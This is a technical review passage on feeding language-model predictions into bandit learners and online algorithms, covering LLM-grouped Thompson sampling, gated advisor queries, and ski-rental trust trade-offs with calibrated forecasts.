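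After 30 rounds, the language model sorts the articles into eight groups, and the learner ranks the groups by their observed click rates. From then on, the learner correlates its draws for the articles, so when one article gets a high draw, similar articles tend to get one too. The correlation is 0.70 within a group, 0.67 between neighbouring groups and 0.09 between the best and worst groups.

Only real clicks update the ranges, so a bad grouping, unlike a bad pseudo-observation, never adds false data to the record. A bad grouping can still affect which articles the learner shows and therefore what it learns. The method needs only one query, of about 620 tokens in the synthetic tests.

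With groups from GPT-5.4, regret over 2,500 rounds of synthetic problems was 18.9% lower than with ordinary Thompson sampling. The researchers also tested the method on the news dataset that Pershin and colleagues used, with 200 articles, five shown per round, and groups from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Regret over 10,000 rounds was 41.1% lower, and the method did better in 134 of 135 paired runs. Giving the model's favourites five imaginary clicks at the start raised regret by 1.1%. This was a small amount of advice given only once, so the result is weak evidence about pseudo-observations added every round.

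However, most of the gain on the synthetic problems had nothing to do with the model's knowledge. Kakaria and colleagues repeated those tests with artificial groupings of known quality:

| Change to Thompson sampling | Change in regret |
|---|---|
| Articles grouped by true quality | −13.9% |
| Articles grouped at random | −13.8% |
| Best articles grouped with the worst | −14.2% |
| No groups, random draws with 60% of the usual spread | −27.1% |

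When two draws are positively correlated, they tend to rise and fall together, so their difference varies less. If both articles are equally uncertain, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard deviation of the difference to √0.3 ≈ 55% of its value for independent draws. The learner then departs less often from the ranking its data suggest. Any grouping therefore reduces exploration. Narrowing the draws directly, without a language model, reduced regret by more.

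The researchers suggest that the groups do matter on the news data, where articles have real topics. This is plausible, but they report no random grouping or narrower draws for that dataset, so the 41.1% could also come largely from less exploration. The benefit also shrank over time on the synthetic problems, to 4.5% after 25,000 rounds with groups from GPT-5.4.

To guard against bad groupings, a second version has a credibility gate. Every 100 rounds, it computes the overlap, the share of the currently best-looking articles that belong to the model's top group, and updates a weight:

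w ← 0.7w + 0.3 × overlap

The learner then mixes correlated and independent draws in the proportions w and 1 − w. The weight w starts at 1 and falls to 0.17 after five checks with no overlap.

| Grouping | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5.4 | 18.9% less regret | 14.1% less regret |
| Best articles grouped with the worst, and this group ranked first | 16.5% more regret | 1.8% more regret |

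The gate prevented most of the harm but also removed a quarter of the gain. The bad grouping did harm here, unlike in the previous table, because the test forced it to the top of the ranking. The gate reduced the gain more in longer runs. With artificial groups based on true quality, the gated learner had 6.6% more regret than ordinary Thompson sampling after 25,000 rounds, while the ungated one still had 3.1% less.

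Kakaria and colleagues traced the problem to the overlap. If only two readers have seen an article and both clicked it, its click rate is perfect, so it counts among the articles that appear best. A few such flukes lower the overlap even if the groups are good. The gate can also miss a bad group that happens to contain the best articles. Kakaria and colleagues suggest ranking articles by a cautious estimate that allows for small samples.

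### Asking only when the answer could change the decision

The gate of Shihab and colleagues decides whether to query the advisor at all. Before each possible query, the system predicts what the advisor might reply and what the agent would do after each reply, which may include rejecting the advice. It then compares the expected return with that of not asking. The agent asks if

estimated gain − safety margin ≥ price of a query

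Suppose an agent is about to turn left. It expects the advisor to reply "left" with 60% probability, which would change nothing, and "right" with 40% probability, which would raise the return by 0.05. The estimated gain from asking is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The agent should ask, because this gain exceeds the safety margin of 0.005 plus the query penalty of 0.01. If the agent would turn left after either reply, the query has no value, however uncertain the agent is. The rule doesn't use the advisor's stated confidence.

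The table shows the results with the smaller of the two advisors, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

| Policy | Return on first task | Calls | Return on second task | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Ask when the estimated gain exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

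On the first task, the gate raised the return by 0.029 ± 0.016 with over 97% fewer calls than always asking. With the larger advisor, the gain was 0.030 ± 0.015. On the second task, the gate made no significant difference with either advisor, but it still made about 60 calls, so it did not detect that the advice was useless there. Always asking clearly hurt performance on both tasks, because the agent followed mediocre advice even after it had learned to do better.

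The choice of when to ask may not explain the gain, since the early schedule did about as well with the same number of calls. The benefit also faded with training, and in a longer run the lead over never asking had shrunk to 0.016 ± 0.022 by episode 500.

The method's formal guarantee doesn't apply to the version that worked. The theorem requires a margin of about 2.14, and with a margin that large the agent never asks for advice. The version that worked uses a much smaller margin based on past estimation errors. When the estimated gain was positive, this margin covered the actual error only 47% of the time, against a target of 90%. Using a separate margin for those cases raised coverage to 85%.

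This rule would undervalue pseudo-observations because it is based only on the effect of the next reply. If an article has been shown 20 times, adding one forecast as a pseudo-observation with a weight of 0.1 can raise its estimated click rate by less than half a percentage point. That will rarely change which article the site shows next, so the gate would seldom query the model, even though 80 such forecasts together count as much as eight real outcomes.

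### Limiting the worst case in advance

Researchers who design algorithms with untrusted predictions usually prove two guarantees. In Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field, they have these definitions:

- Consistency is the highest possible ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest achievable cost when the prediction is exactly right.
- Robustness is the highest possible ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

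Lower is better for both. The earlier guarantees for a mobile device that sends updates were a trade-off of this kind.

The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last and can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100. With perfect foresight, the skier would buy at once if the season lasted more than 100 days and rent otherwise. Without a prediction, the best fixed plan is to rent for about 100 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice the minimum.

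Now suppose a forecaster predicts the length of the season. Before the season starts, the skier chooses a level of distrust d between 0 and 1 and follows this rule:

1. If the forecast is 100 days or more, buy at the start of day 100 × d.
2. If the forecast is shorter, buy at the start of day 100 / d.

With d = 0.5, a skier who gets a forecast of a long season rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total of 149. If the season is long, the minimum possible total is 100, so the ratio is 1.49. If the season ends on day 50, the minimum is 50 and the ratio is 2.98. A skier who gets a forecast of a short season keeps renting and buys only if the season reaches day 200. This is ideal if the forecast is right, but if the season lasts 200 days or more, the total is 199 + 100 = 299, or 2.99 times the minimum.

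In general, the rule has a consistency of 1 + d and a robustness of 1 + 1/d:

| Distrust d | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 (ignore the forecast) | 2 | 2 |

When buying is expensive compared with a day's rent, a rule that makes no random choices can't improve one number without making the other worse, so trusting the advice more always raises the possible loss. These limits apply to numerical advice from any source, including a language model. For free-form text, though, Zhao and colleagues point out that someone first has to define what counts as an error.

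The skier chooses d before knowing how wrong the forecast is. Zhao and colleagues stress that a rule which adjusts its trust along the way needs an error signal it can observe in time and a separate proof. In calibration gating, the running error provides this signal, but the proposition behind the method concerns the best weight for a single average and doesn't cover the worst case. On the news site, a cap on the total weight of advice per article is closer to the skier's d, because the designer sets it beforehand and a lower cap limits both the harm from bad forecasts and the benefit from good ones.

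### Setting the trust for each prediction

A single d gives a confident forecast and a hesitant one the same trust. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, instead use a forecast that states the probability v of a season longer than b days, where b is the price of the skis. If the skier rents for k days and then buys, with k below b, the cost ratio is at most 1 + k/b in a long season and 1 + b/k in a short one. If v is calibrated, the expected ratio is therefore at most

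1 + v × k/b + (1 − v) × b/k

This is lowest at k = b√((1 − v)/v), where it equals 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). Renting for the full b days gives an expected ratio of at most 1 + v, which is better as long as v is below 0.8. The rule is therefore to buy early only when the stated probability is above 80%:

| Stated probability of a long season | Days of renting if skis cost 100 | Expected ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|
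| 10% | 100 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 100 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 100 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 33 | 1.60 |
| 98% | 14 | 1.28 |

The bound never exceeds 1.8, and Shen and colleagues prove that no other deterministic rule can guarantee a lower one for every calibrated forecaster. The bound holds only on average, however, so a skier who buys on day 14 can still pay several times the minimum.

A calibrated forecaster with no knowledge does little harm under this rule. If 30% of seasons are long and the forecaster says 30% every year, the skier always rents for 100 days, as they would without a forecast. The skier trusts an uninformative forecast only if long seasons are so common that buying early makes sense anyway.

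The rule can also allow for miscalibration of up to α, the largest gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency. To do so, it raises the threshold for buying early to (4 + 3α)/5 and lengthens the renting period. These changes also limit the worst-case ratio, which is about 4.3 when α is 0.1.

But the rule tolerates only small errors. With α = 0.1 and a forecast of 90%, the bound on the expected ratio is 2.09, worse than the 2 that the skier can guarantee by ignoring the forecast. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for edible mushrooms were off by 0.29 on average, and with α that large, a skier following the rule would ignore every forecast below about 97%. A language model's raw probabilities would usually need recalibration on past outcomes before the skier could use them.

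Shen and colleagues compare their rule with one based on conformal intervals. For a yes-or-no outcome, such an interval contains both answers unless one of them is nearly certain. A 95% interval for a click with a probability of 8% would include both "click" and "no click", so it would not help the site choose an article, whereas a calibrated estimate of 8% would.

They also tested the rule on bicycle hire in New York, where riders can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. With forecasts from a small neural network, it had the lowest average cost of the four methods, though the ranking varied with the price of the pass. In a second test, on 110,204 hospital admissions, a scheduler used predictions of sepsis to decide which patients to treat first. Finely graded calibrated probabilities led to less serious delays than a high-or-low label. Neither test used a language model.

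### Matching the design to the problem

The designs suit different problems, and two of them have a simpler rival that needs testing first.

| Situation | Design | Price or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts differ between readers but have the wrong scale, and each article gets many showings | Correct the average outcome with the forecasts (MLA-UCB) | Saves only about ρ² of the regret and ignores the advisor's ranking of the articles |
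| Experiments are expensive but precise, and predictions are cheap | Scaled prediction plus learned correction (LABO) | Needs enough experiments to learn where the predictions go wrong |
| There are many arms with real similarities, and the budget allows one query | Let the model group the arms | Test against random groups and reduced exploration first |
| Queries are expensive, and a reply can change the next action | Ask when the estimated gain exceeds the price | Test against a fixed schedule of early queries first |
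| The decision is costly to reverse, and the advisor has no record | Fix the level of trust in advance | Costs more than necessary even when the advice is perfect |
| Similar decisions recur, and past outcomes are available for recalibration | Set the trust for each prediction by its calibrated probability | Protects well on average but less well in the worst case |
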